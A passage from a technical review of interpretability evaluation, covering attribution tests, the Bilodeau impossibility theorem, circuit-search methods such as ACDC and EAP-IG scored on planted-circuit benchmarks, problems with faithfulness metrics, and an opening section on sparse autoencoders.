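*XAI-TRIS* (2023) extends these tests to nonlinear tasks by planting tetrominoes, the four-block shapes from Tetris, in noisy images. *EXACT* (2024), a platform for such tests, describes a version where one class has a T shape near the top left and the other has an L shape near the bottom right. In some versions, the noise is smoothed so that nearby pixels are similar. A model can then use background pixels to estimate the noise inside a shape and subtract it. Attribution methods often highlighted these background pixels, which lowered their scores. As in the linear test, the highlighting may accurately describe what the model does.

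Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, used real images instead, about 45,000 brain scans from the UK Biobank, a large health study. They left the scans unaltered and chose what the networks had to predict, in four stages:

| What the network predicts | Where the attribution should be |
|---|---|
| A measurement of one brain region, corrected to be specific to it | That region |
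| An artificial disease defined by several such measurements | Those regions |
| The total amount of damage to the brain's white matter | The damaged areas in each person's scan |
| The person's age | No exact answer, only a comparison with earlier research on ageing |

To check the first stage, they removed the region from the scans, and the networks' predictions became almost useless. They then measured how much of each map's total score fell inside the correct region, how often each method found that region, and how often it highlighted wrong ones.

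GradCAM and LRP, the two most widely used methods in brain imaging, did badly. GradCAM, which builds a coarse map from one of a network's later layers, often missed the correct region even when there was only one. LRP highlighted large areas outside the correct region. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the input, was consistently accurate. On ordinary photographs, GradCAM and LRP scored well and SmoothGrad less well. Siegel and colleagues suggest that the design of GradCAM and LRP suits photographs, which have distinct objects and sharp edges, better than brain scans.

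However, removing the region does not rule out suppressors. In the medical example, deleting the reading would leave only sex, which can't predict the disease on its own, although the full model uses both. A network that predicts a region's brightness might also use the rest of the scan to correct for overall brightness, and the removal check wouldn't reveal this. Some of the relevance outside the correct region could be genuine. But suppressors alone probably don't explain LRP's poor results, because SmoothGrad did well on the same networks even though it is based on gradients, which also respond to suppressors. A more direct check would be to alter the areas that LRP highlighted and see whether the predictions changed.

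### An impossibility theorem

People often use attributions to predict what would happen if an input changed a little, for example whether a higher income would improve someone's chance of getting a loan. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some popular methods can't reliably answer such questions. The theorem has three conditions:

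- The method is complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP meet both requirements.
- The input can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside the small range in question.
- The possible models include ones that behave in any given way within that range and are piecewise linear outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size are flexible enough for this.

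Under these conditions, take any two ways in which a model might behave within the range, such as rising or falling. For any test that tries to distinguish them using only the attribution,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where sensitivity and specificity are the test's worst-case rates of correctly recognising each behaviour. A coin toss does equally well.

An example with one input shows why. Suppose the input's current value is 1 and its baseline is 0. Let one model be f(x) = x, and let another be g(x) = 3x up to x = ½ and 2 − x after that. Both go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the current value, so completeness requires a score of 1 for each. But increasing x slightly from 1 raises f and lowers g, and the gradient distinguishes the two. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always detects whether a model is sensitive to a small enough change.

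The theorem concerns the worst case over all permitted models, so the methods might still work on networks trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, training ten networks on each. They varied one input at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction. They then checked whether the attributions predicted which direction would raise the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the input, meaning it varied more than in 80% of comparison cases. Integrated gradients and SHAP did about as well as guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

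If only one input changes from its baseline value, its integrated gradients score is still the exact effect of that change. The score is unreliable for small changes near the current value. Attribution patching, by contrast, uses the slope at the current value to predict the effect of a change that may be large.

Bilodeau and colleagues suggest measuring the effect directly by changing the input and running the model many times. In one example with ten inputs and a limit on how steeply the output can change, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a sensitive model more than 90% of the time without any false alarms.

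## Automated circuit search on planted circuits

Patching and attribution can score a network's connections one at a time. Automated circuit search tries to find a whole circuit, which is a set of connections that work together. Even a small language model has too many connections to test every combination, so each search method needs a shortcut.

### Pruning one connection at a time

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. It starts with the whole network and works backwards from the output:

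1. Take the part nearest the output and list the edges that lead into it.
2. Cut one of these edges by giving it the activation it has on a corrupted prompt. Edges cut earlier stay cut.
3. Measure how far the output now is from the full network's output, usually with the Kullback–Leibler divergence.
4. If the cut increased this distance by less than a threshold τ, make it permanent. Otherwise, restore the edge.
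5. Do the same for the part's other edges, then move to the next part back.

A higher τ gives a smaller circuit. Because the cuts accumulate, ACDC handles redundancy better than ablating one part at a time. In the four-unit OR network with a = 1 and a corrupted input of a = 0, cutting h₁ changes nothing, so the cut is permanent. Cutting h₂ then lowers the output from 1 to 0, so h₂ stays. ACDC finds one of the two working units, and the order of the cuts determines which one. If the data also include inputs with a = 0, ACDC keeps both units, because cutting either one raises the output on those inputs.

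On the "Mary and John" task, one ACDC run took eight minutes and kept nine attention heads, all among the 26 in the published circuit. Runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours.

### Learning a mask

Subnetwork probing decides on all the parts together. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, used it to look for a subset of a language model's weights that could do a linguistic task. Conmy and colleagues adapted it to circuits by giving each part a mask value Z between 0 and 1, which blends two activations:

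activation used = Z × clean activation + (1 − Z) × corrupted activation

Gradient descent adjusts the masks, while the network's weights stay fixed, to minimise

distance from the full network's output + λ × Σ P(Zᵢ ≠ 0)

The second term penalises large circuits. It contains probabilities because the mask values are random during training, and gradient descent adjusts their distributions. The method draws each value from a range slightly wider than 0 to 1, then clips it so that it can be exactly 0 or 1. At the end, it rounds every mask value to 0 or 1.

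In the OR network at a = 1, keeping only h₁ reproduces the output just as accurately as keeping both units, with half the size penalty, so subnetwork probing also tends to drop one of them.

The basic version masks parts of the network, and researchers count an edge as found if the method kept the parts at both ends. This version therefore can't leave out an edge between two parts it keeps. An edge-level version gives every edge its own mask.

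### The area under the ROC curve

Each value of τ or λ gives a different circuit, so a fair comparison has to cover many values. The usual tool is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots two rates against each other:

true-positive rate = circuit edges kept / all circuit edges

false-positive rate = other edges kept / all other edges

Suppose a network has six edges and only A and B belong to the circuit. As the threshold falls, a method keeps A first, then adds C, then B, then the other three.

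| Edges kept | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| A | ½ | 0 |
| A, C | ½ | ¼ |
| A, C, B | 1 | ¼ |
| All six | 1 | 1 |

The curve's height is ½ until the false-positive rate reaches ¼, and 1 after that. The area under it is ½ × ¼ + 1 × ¾ = 0.875. This is also the share of pairs of one circuit edge and one non-circuit edge in which the method kept the circuit edge first (7 of 8). A perfect ranking has an area of 1, and random rankings average 0.5.

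### Results on 16 planted circuits

Gupta and colleagues calculated this area for five methods on the 16 main InterpBench models. ACDC did best overall, but it did not clearly outperform every other method.

| ACDC compared with | p-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Subnetwork probing on parts | 0.0004 | 0.74 |
| Subnetwork probing on edges | 0.028 | 0.54 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.00006 | 0.91 |
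| Edge attribution with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) | 0.099 | 0.56 |

The effect size is the chance that a randomly chosen ACDC area is higher than a randomly chosen area from the other method, so 0.5 means no difference. The p-values appear to come from comparing the methods model by model, which would explain why an effect of only 0.54 is significant. ACDC's lead over edge-level subnetwork probing was small but fairly consistent.

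Gupta and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC on these tasks, which is a little too strong because a test on 16 models can easily miss a modest difference. It is much clearer that plain edge attribution performs poorly, since every other method beat it significantly.

Gupta and colleagues explain edge attribution's poor results by the very small gradients that training left in the models. They used cross-entropy as the metric for edge attribution on the classification tasks, and cross-entropy is nearly flat when a model is confident in the right answer. If the right answer has a probability of 0.9999, the slope with respect to that answer's logit is only −0.0001. Shrinking every gradient equally would leave the ranking of edges unchanged, so the problem is probably that the slope is flat in some places and not in others. EAP-IG can avoid some of the flat places because it computes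 gradients on blended inputs.

Small gradients are a less convincing explanation for the weak results of basic subnetwork probing, because the edge-level version also depends on gradients and came a close third. The basic version cannot drop an edge between two parts it keeps, which may have hurt its results more.

ACDC did unusually badly on Case 33, a model that checks whether each token's length is odd or even. Every other method except plain edge attribution did better, and Gupta and colleagues leave the reason to future work. Faulty planting doesn't seem to be the cause, because patching the part of the model that holds the planted circuit always changed the output, and patching anything else never did.

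### The 2023 comparison

Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with subnetwork probing on five circuits and described the results as mixed. Researchers had found three of the circuits by hand in language models: the "Mary and John" circuit, one for choosing a later year, and one for completing Python documentation. The other two were compiled programs. The comparison also included head importance, a gradient score equal to attribution patching without the sign.

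| Circuit | Replacement, and measure of the output | ACDC | Subnetwork probing | Head importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python documentation | Corrupted, divergence | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| "Mary and John" | Corrupted, divergence | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| "Mary and John" | Corrupted, margin | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Later year | Corrupted, divergence | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Later year | Corrupted, probability difference | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
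| Compiled fraction program | Corrupted, distance | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Compiled fraction program | Zeros, distance | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Compiled reversal program | Corrupted, distance | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.58 |
| Compiled reversal program | Zeros, distance | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.58 |

Changing the measure was enough to move ACDC from first place to last on two of the circuits. Changing the replacement took it from 0.20 to a perfect score on the reversal program. Zeros probably suit compiled networks because their unused parts already output zero. (Areas far below 0.5 needn't mean that a method is worse than guessing. Conmy and colleagues joined the points of each curve pessimistically, as if all the wrong edges arrived before the right ones, which penalises a method that jumps from a tiny circuit to a huge one.)

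In the main settings, with corrupted activations and the divergence or distance, ACDC had a larger area than subnetwork probing on all five circuits. The InterpBench result is therefore more consistent with the earlier one than it seems. Five circuits were too few to reach significance at the 0.05 level, since even five wins out of five have a two-sided p-value of 2 × (½)⁵ = 0.0625.

Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits found by hand were also unreliable. Their version of the "Mary and John" circuit has 1,041 edges because they connected every head in one group to every head in the next. In the documentation circuit, two of the original eight heads were irrelevant, and ACDC found another head that the original researchers had added later. Scoring a search against such a circuit can penalize correct results. In a planted network, researchers have a much better reason to count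 a missing edge as the method's error.

ACDC can also miss parts of a circuit. The "Mary and John" circuit includes heads that lower the score of the right name. When ACDC used the margin as its measure, it never found these heads, because removing one of them improves the margin. When it used the divergence, it found them only at very low thresholds, along with many heads that aren't in the published circuit.

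### What a high area leaves out

A method can have a high area under the ROC curve and still produce a bad circuit, because the area summarises the whole ranking of edges. Suppose a circuit has two edges and the network has 100 others. If a method ranks five wrong edges above both right ones, its area is 0.95, but a two-edge circuit built from its top-ranked edges contains neither right edge.

In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) counted errors in the circuits themselves, using the same 16 models. They also tested a new method, CircuitLasso, which predicts each part's activations from those of all earlier parts with a Lasso regression and draws an edge wherever a coefficient isn't zero. It uses no interventions or network gradients. The last row of the table is a baseline calculated from the paper's edge counts.

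| Method | Missed edges per model | False edges per model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 2.23 | 0.85 | 3.08 |
| EAP-IG | 1.65 | 0.54 | 2.19 |
| CircuitLasso | 1.90 | 0.44 | 2.34 |
| Returning no edges at all | 3.31 | 0 | 3.31 |

Plain edge attribution was barely better than returning nothing. EAP-IG found only half of the planted edges. Nine of the circuits have two edges, presumably one into a single part and one out of it, and EAP-IG found exactly one of the two in each. That is half right by edge count, but a circuit missing either edge has no path from the input to the output. Yin and colleagues did not test ACDC.

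CircuitLasso's success is surprising because it is a correlational method, and such methods can't tell a working part from an idle copy such as h₃. The way the planted models were trained may explain it. Gupta and colleagues expect the strictness loss to keep parts outside the circuit constant on the task's inputs. A constant part can't correlate with anything, so these models would have few idle copies to mislead a regression. Some outside parts do vary, as the drops under mean ablation showed, but ordinary networks probably contain many more misleading correlations.

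ACDC may have benefited from the training too, because both rely on patching. Any advantage it has over gradient methods on these models may be smaller on networks trained in the usual way.

Even a perfect area under the curve shows only that a search correctly identified which parts connect to which. The OR, AND and averaging versions of the four-unit network have the same edges, so a search could score 1 on all three without revealing which function any of them computes. The InterpBench scoring is coarser still. The search methods treat a head's queries, keys and values separately, but the planted answer specifies only whole heads, so Gupta and colleagues gave credit for a head if a method found any of the three. A method could therefore get credit for a head even if it misidentified whether the information affects where the head attends or what it copies.

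### The MIB benchmark

Mueller and colleagues built MIB to compare methods on standard tasks and models, with public leaderboards for new entries. It has one track for circuits and one for variables. Nearly all the results come from four pretrained models, ranging from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks are the "Mary and John" sentences, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions.

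Nobody knows the true circuits in these models, so the circuit track scores faithfulness. If m is the margin between the right answer and the answer to the corrupted prompt, a circuit C in a network N has the faithfulness

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where ∅ means that every part has its corrupted activation. A value of 1 means that the circuit has the full network's margin. One of the benchmark's two measures, the circuit–model distance, is the average gap between f and 1 as the share of edges kept goes from 0 to 1, so 0 is best. The other is the area under f itself, which rewards circuits that do the task well even if they outperform the full model.

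Only one column of the results comes from a model with a planted circuit, the one Mueller and colleagues trained for the "Mary and John" task. The table compares that model's edge-level areas with circuit–model distances for two pretrained models on the same task. Unless marked otherwise, the methods replaced activations with corrupted ones.

| Method | Planted circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2 small (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 0.5B (lower is better) |
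|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Edge attribution, mean replacement | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Learned edge mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Edge attribution | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Attribution for whole parts | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
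| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |

The benchmark's main conclusion, that attribution and learned masks find the best circuits, is therefore based mostly on faithfulness measured in pretrained models. The planted-circuit column covers only one network, and random scores got 0.44 on it instead of 0.5, so gaps of a few hundredths mean little. On that network, plain edge attribution scored slightly higher than the version of EAP-IG that blends inputs, although EAP-IG had clearly beaten it across the 16 InterpBench models.

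Exact patching had the lowest area on the planted circuit, even though it measures the effects that attribution only estimates. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples, since the method is slow. They also note that exact patching tests each edge alone, which may not predict the effect of cutting many together. However, attribution has the same weakness and did much better.

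Information flow routes use no interventions. The method keeps an edge if the sending part's output resembles the receiving part's input. Like CircuitLasso, it did reasonably well on a planted circuit, but on Qwen its circuits were hardly more faithful than random ones. This is only a hint that planted networks make such methods look better than they are, because the two columns measure different things.

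The second track doesn't use planted networks. Researchers propose an algorithm for a task and measure how often swapping a supposed variable inside the model changes its answer as the algorithm predicts. Distributed alignment search did best, as one might expect, since it is the only method that learns its directions from the algorithm. On the multiple-choice questions, it averaged 77% across the layers of Gemma-2 2B for the position of the right answer, compared with 63% for selected neurons and 51% for selected sparse-autoencoder features. For the carried 1 in two-digit addition, it reached only 56%. Because that variable wasn't planted, Mueller and colleagues can't tell whether the methods missed it or the model doesn't have it.

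### Newer search methods

Later work has mostly continued to use pretrained models. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), an entry in a contest based on MIB, kept the EAP-IG scores but changed the rule for selecting edges. Selecting the edges with the largest scores regardless of sign often produced circuits that misrepresented the model's behaviour, and the new rule made the circuits more faithful.

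*IBCircuit* (2026) learns a mask and, like the 2023 comparison, treats circuits found by hand as the correct answer. It beat the older methods on the "Mary and John" circuit but lost to ACDC on the later-year circuit. In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) collect thirteen search methods in one library and recommend EAP-IG as the default. They class six as stable because they tested them on four families of language model, which is evidence that the methods run reliably but not that they find the right circuit. Geng and colleagues, by contrast, reran ACDC, edge attribution, EAP-IG and edge-level subnetwork probing on InterpBench.

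## How circuits are scored, and when the score prefers the worse one

In an ordinary language model there is no planted circuit to compare with, so researchers usually choose between circuits by their faithfulness. A common score is the negative Kullback–Leibler divergence between the full model's output and the circuit's:

F(C) = −average over prompts of Σₜ p(t) ln( p(t) / q(t) )

Here p(t) is the probability the full model gives to output t, and q(t) is the probability the circuit gives it. A circuit that matches the model perfectly scores 0, and any other circuit scores below 0.

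Replacing the outside signals also changes the inputs to the remaining parts, which may then compute something they never would in the intact model. Geng and colleagues call this context distortion. It occurs even in the four-unit OR network, whose output is min(1, h₁ + h₂). If a circuit keeps only h₁, its output depends on what replaces the other units, although h₁ carries a in every test below. With zeros, the output is always right. With means, it is ½ instead of 0 whenever a = 0. With activations from random inputs, it is wrong a quarter of the time. In the AND version, the same circuit does worst with zeros, which make the output 0 even when a = 1.

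### One circuit, many scores

Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders measured how much such choices matter in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*. Besides the replacement value, a researcher must choose whether to replace whole parts or single edges, and whether to replace them at every token or only at certain positions. No two of the seven earlier studies they reviewed made the same set of choices.

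The original study of the "Mary and John" circuit replaced whole components with their mean activations and found that the circuit recovered 87% of the full model's margin between the two names. When Miller and colleagues instead replaced single edges, at the token positions that the circuit specifies, the median recovery was well over 100%. The score also depended on whether they averaged the margins before dividing or divided on each prompt and then averaged. Suppose the full model's margins on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. The average margins are equal, so the first method gives 100%. The second gives 75% on one prompt and 200% on the other, for an average of 137.5%. On a few real prompts, the recovery was in the tens of thousands of percent.

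A circuit for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays got every answer wrong with activations from other prompts. Those prompts were always about an athlete from a different sport, so the replacements supplied evidence for a wrong answer. (The circuit's discoverers had only wanted to find where the model recalls the fact, so this doesn't refute them.)

The choice of replacement activation can even change which circuit is correct in a compiled model. In the program that calculates the fraction of "x" tokens, one edge carries the input to the attention head that does the averaging, and the head uses it only to read the tokens' positions. Positions are the same in every prompt, so the circuit doesn't need the edge if the replacement comes from another prompt, but it does if the replacement is zeros, which delete the position information. The 2023 comparison of ACDC with other search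 methods used activations from other prompts but scored the results against the circuit that is correct for zeros. With the matching answer and edge-level versions of the methods, all three found the circuits of both compiled programs perfectly. ACDC's low areas of 0.68 and 0.20 on these programs therefore reflect the choice of answer key more than the quality of the method.

Rankings of single parts also depend on what replaces the ablated activations. When Gong and colleagues looked for backup heads by ablating heads one at a time, this approach scored 0.60 with zeros, 0.69 with activations from other prompts and 0.75 with means. Their own method scored at least 0.94 with every replacement they tried.

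*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) defends mean ablation by arguing that unnatural activations should harm a circuit's performance much more often than they help it. A high score would then be trustworthy and, if anything, too low. This is a reasonable defence of a single circuit's score, but it is less helpful for choosing between two circuits, because mean ablation may harm the better one more.

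### Pairs of equal size

Geng and colleagues tested how often the score prefers the worse circuit. They used ten InterpBench models and four tasks in pretrained models: the "Mary and John" sentences, choosing a later year, completing Python documentation, and predicting the letters of an acronym. Each task had a reference circuit, either planted or previously published. They made rival circuits by replacing some of the reference circuit's components with the same number from outside it. They replaced between one component and three quarters of the circuit, with up to 30 random versions of each size.

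They scored every circuit on 100 prompts, and used another 100 to measure what they treat as its true quality:

Q(C) = share of answers on which the circuit agrees with the full model

The full model's mistakes count as answers the circuit should reproduce, except in the later-year task, where Q is the share of the circuit's answers that are later years. Q was always measured with the signals from outside the circuit replaced by activations from other prompts. A pair of circuits is misranked if the one with the lower Q has the higher faithfulness.

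They then repeated the comparison on circuits found by four search methods: ACDC, edge attribution patching, EAP-IG and edge-level subnetwork probing. Thirty runs of each method on each of the 14 tasks gave 1,680 circuits, all cut to the size of the reference circuit. In the table, the first figure in each cell is the percentage of pairs that the score misranked. The second is the median loss of Q, in percentage points, from choosing the higher-scoring circuit in those pairs. The pairs here exclude the reference circuits.

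| Circuits compared | Activations from other prompts | Means | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited, pretrained models | 5.7 / 1.00 | 15.5 / 3.00 | 32.1 / 14.11 |
| Edited, InterpBench | 3.1 / 0.52 | 6.0 / 1.54 | 33.2 / 13.67 |
| Found by search, pretrained models | 18.0 / 0.67 | 27.6 / 1.00 | 41.2 / 1.67 |
| Found by search, InterpBench | 8.7 / 0.11 | 12.0 / 0.33 | 28.9 / 0.37 |

Replacing activations with zeros gave the worst rankings overall, but not on every task. On the later-year task, misranking among edited circuits rose from 4.4% with activations from other prompts to 53.4% with zeros, with an average loss of 25.5 points. In comparisons with the published "Mary and John" circuit, 33.9% of pairs were misranked with mean activations and 3.9% with zeros.

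Larger edits did not reliably make it easier to tell the edited circuit from the published one. With mean ablation, the score wrongly ranked 2 of 30 edited "Mary and John" circuits above the published one after a single edit, 25 of 30 after edits to 5% of the circuit, and none after edits to half of it.

Changing the measure of the output didn't solve the problem either. Among the circuits that the search methods found in pretrained models, scoring with activations from other prompts misranked 16.4% of pairs when the measure was the margin between right and wrong answers, and 17.6% when it was the difference in their probabilities.

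The most striking failures involve planted circuits. Edited InterpBench circuits were compared with the planted ones 1,769 times. When the replacement activations were zeros, the edited circuit scored higher in 364 of these comparisons even though its Q was at least 5 points lower. This happened once with mean activations and never with activations from other prompts. In InterpBench's model 93, the planted circuit agreed with the full model on 99.9% of answers. Circuits with three quarters of its edges replaced agreed on 10.8% on average, yet all 30 of them scored higher than the planted circuit when zeros were used.

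The reason may be that parts outside a planted circuit can add a constant vector in these models, and only setting those parts to zero removes it. Without that vector, the planted circuit itself may stop working, and the score would then compare two broken circuits.

### The circuits that the search methods found

The search results were mostly good by the same measure. The table gives the average Q, as a percentage, of each method's distinct circuits. The last row averages the ten InterpBench models.

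| Task | Reference | Edge attribution | EAP-IG | ACDC | Edge-level probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary and John" | 99.0 | 90.5 | 98.1 | 94.7 | 85.6 |
| Later year | 99.7 | 95.8 | 99.7 | 98.7 | 99.8 |
| Python documentation | 34.0 | 27.9 | 34.5 | 36.0 | 37.2 |
| Acronyms | 87.7 | 84.3 | 83.0 | 85.5 | 33.1 |
| InterpBench | 99.0 | 86.7 | 99.9 | 97.9 | 98.2 |

Edge attribution's InterpBench average hides two failures, at 25.8% and 59.1%. Its other eight averages were all above 95%.

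In pretrained models, with activations from other prompts, the share of circuit pairs that the score misranked ranged from 13.2% for edge-level probing to 24.4% for EAP-IG. Many of EAP-IG's circuits were almost equally good, which made them harder to rank, so its higher rate doesn't mean that its circuits were worse. Choosing the wrong one also mattered less, with an average loss of 1.1 points in its misranked pairs.

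### Is the better circuit really better?

All of these results depend on Q, which scores a circuit by its answers rather than by its overlap with the planted circuit. On InterpBench, EAP-IG's circuits had a slightly higher Q than the planted ones. Yin and colleagues, who compared edges directly, found that EAP-IG missed half of the planted edges.

The two results are compatible because the circuits differ greatly in size. InterpBench specifies which parts belong to a circuit and keeps all their outputs. To reproduce this with edges, Geng and colleagues had to keep every outgoing edge of every planted part, which in one model increased the number of edges from the 30 listed to 587. These larger circuits reproduce InterpBench's own version almost exactly, but many of their edges could do little. Keeping all of a part's edges can also inflate a circuit's score. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*,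 Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found that it raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the edges that a search had chosen.

Judging by Q can count a correct choice as an error. In three InterpBench models, EAP-IG's circuits had almost perfect agreement, while the planted circuits had between 97.8% and 99.4%. With zero ablation, the planted circuit got the higher score in all 85 comparisons. The study counts these as misrankings, though someone looking for the planted mechanism would count them as successes.

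Agreement and divergence also measure different things. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.55 and "John" 0.45, while one circuit gives them 0.49 and 0.51 and another gives them 0.95 and 0.05. The first circuit favours the wrong name with a divergence of only 0.007, and the second favours the right name with a divergence of 0.69. The study would rate the second circuit better on this prompt, though the first is much closer to the model's probabilities. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the two measures can differ this way, and restrict their claim to behaviour.

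Q always uses activations from other prompts, so it favors scores that use them too. Misranking increases with means and zeros partly because different replacements rank circuits differently. If Q had used zeros, scores that use activations from other prompts might have looked unreliable.

The choice of replacement activations also affects what Q can detect. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested the published circuit for Python documentation on prompts that the full model answers correctly. The circuit gave the same answer 77.1% of the time when the replacements were means and 47.2% when they were activations from other prompts. The reference circuit's Q of 34% on that task may therefore depend heavily on the replacements, and the misranked pairs there compare circuits that usually fail.

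Q also gives little weight to the model's mistakes, because the model makes so few. Zhang and colleagues found 225 errors in a set of 26,000 "Mary and John" prompts, so a circuit could reproduce none of them and lose less than one point of agreement. With means, the published circuit and those from three search methods matched 97.3–99.5% of the model's correct answers but only 11.4–41.7% of its errors. Adding 63 combinations of head and token position to the published circuit raised its share of reproduced errors from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered its agreement on correct answers by only 0.41 points. The published circuit had evidently left out computations that produce specific mistakes.

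Many of the reversals are also small. On three of the four tasks in pretrained models, Q comes from 300 answers (100 prompts, each with three sets of replacement activations), so the median loss of 0.67 points among search results amounts to two answers. The median of 0.11 points on InterpBench amounts to three answers out of 2,700. Geng and colleagues set no minimum difference when they counted misrankings, and another 100 prompts might often have changed which circuit counted as better.

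Larger losses did occur with activations from other prompts, mainly among the edited circuits. Of the misranked pairs, 333 of 2,879 in pretrained models and 1,138 of 4,787 on InterpBench lost at least 5 points. Among search results, only 36 of 959 and 2 of 1,310 did, respectively. The evidence therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the study's title, *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, suggests. A small advantage in faithfulness is weak evidence that one circuit reproduces the model's answers better than another of the same size. With activations from other prompts, however, choosing the higher-scoring search result usually loses few points.

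The case against using zeros is stronger on planted networks. It doesn't depend on a few answers, because the planted circuit scored worse than circuits that reproduced hardly any of the model's behaviour.

### Restoring the original signals

Geng and colleagues also tested whether context distortion causes the misrankings. They selected 100 pairs from the search results that were misranked on both sets of prompts, all with a loss of at least 0.5 points. In each pair, they restored some of the replaced signals to their values in the intact model and scored both circuits again.

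They grouped the signals by the part that receives them and tried ten random selections of these groups at each of five sizes, from 80% of the groups down to 5%. A repair counted only if the same selection corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts. They found a repair for 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the 50 that had used activations from other prompts. With only 5% of the groups, they repaired 60 pairs, typically by restoring the inputs of a single part.

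These repairs show that the rankings are sensitive to the replaced signals, sometimes to very few of them. They are weaker evidence that distortion caused the wrong rankings. With up to 50 attempts per pair, a search might reverse many close rankings, whether or not they were correct. Restoring 80% of the groups also brings both circuits much closer to the full model, so a small difference could decide their order. One control would be to run the same search on correctly ranked pairs and count how many it reverses. Geng and colleagues ran no matched random controls, and they note that the restored signals may supply information that the circuit could not have computed itself.

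### Comparison with random circuits

A faithfulness score is easier to interpret beside the scores of other circuits. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned this idea into statistical tests and applied them to two compiled circuits and four found in trained transformers. Three of the tests are strict:

- Equivalence: the circuit does better than the full model on about half of the prompts and worse on the other half.
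- Independence: once the circuit is removed, the remaining network's performance on a prompt is unrelated to the full model's.
- Minimality: removing any edge from the circuit matters more than removing an edge from a random path added to it.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Repeating an earlier sequence | Fail | Pass | Pass |
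| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| "Mary and John" | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The compiled circuits pass the equivalence test by design, because their output is identical to the full model's. The documentation circuit's pass is doubtful because, according to the paper's appendix, fewer than half of its edges mattered more than the random edges. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the later-year circuit's edges, and a fifth of those in the "Mary and John" circuit, with little effect on faithfulness.

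Even so, both circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. Faithfulness can evidently distinguish a published circuit from a random one. Geng and colleagues' comparisons are harder because many of the circuits they compare differ only slightly in quality.

Faithfulness measures how much performance a circuit can support, but as *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) points out, other parts may compensate when the circuit is removed, as h₂ does for h₁ in the OR network. The independence test also covers this compensation, which faithfulness leaves out. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) therefore reports a second score, completeness, which measures the performance that remains after ablating the circuit and is ideally 0.

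The results of removal tests also depend on what replaces the removed activations. When Shi and colleagues used activations from altered prompts, they found that knocking out the "Mary and John" circuit did more damage than knocking out the entire model, and the same was true of the later-year circuit. This did not happen when they used zeros instead.

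## Sparse autoencoders tested on planted features

Most circuits consist of whole attention heads and MLPs, but a single head or MLP can carry many variables at once. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to separate these variables, which they call features. A sparse autoencoder learns a list of directions from a large collection of activations, without the labelled variable that a probe needs.

### More features than dimensions

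A space with 100 dimensions has only 100 perpendicular directions, but it has room for thousands that are nearly perpendicular. That is how superposition lets a network represent more features than it has dimensions. An activation x would then be a weighted sum of feature directions,

x = Σ aⱼfⱼ

where fⱼ is the direction of feature j, scaled to length 1, and aⱼ is the feature's strength, which is zero for most features on any one input.

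Superposition makes features interfere with each other, so it works well only if few are active at once. The simplest way to read a feature's strength is to take the dot product of x with its direction, which is exact only if the directions are perpendicular. Two random directions in d dimensions typically have a dot product of about 1/√d, so k other active features, each with a strength of 1, add an error of about √(k/d). With 3 active features in 128 dimensions, the error is about 0.15. With 20 in 100 dimensions, it is about 0.45, and an absent feature can easily appear to have a strength of 0.5.

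A sparse autoencoder is a small network with an encoder, which turns an activation into a long list of numbers called latents, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from them:

z = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Σ zⱼdⱼ + c

The learned directions dⱼ are the autoencoder's dictionary, W is the encoder's matrix, and b and c are constant vectors. Training minimises the average of

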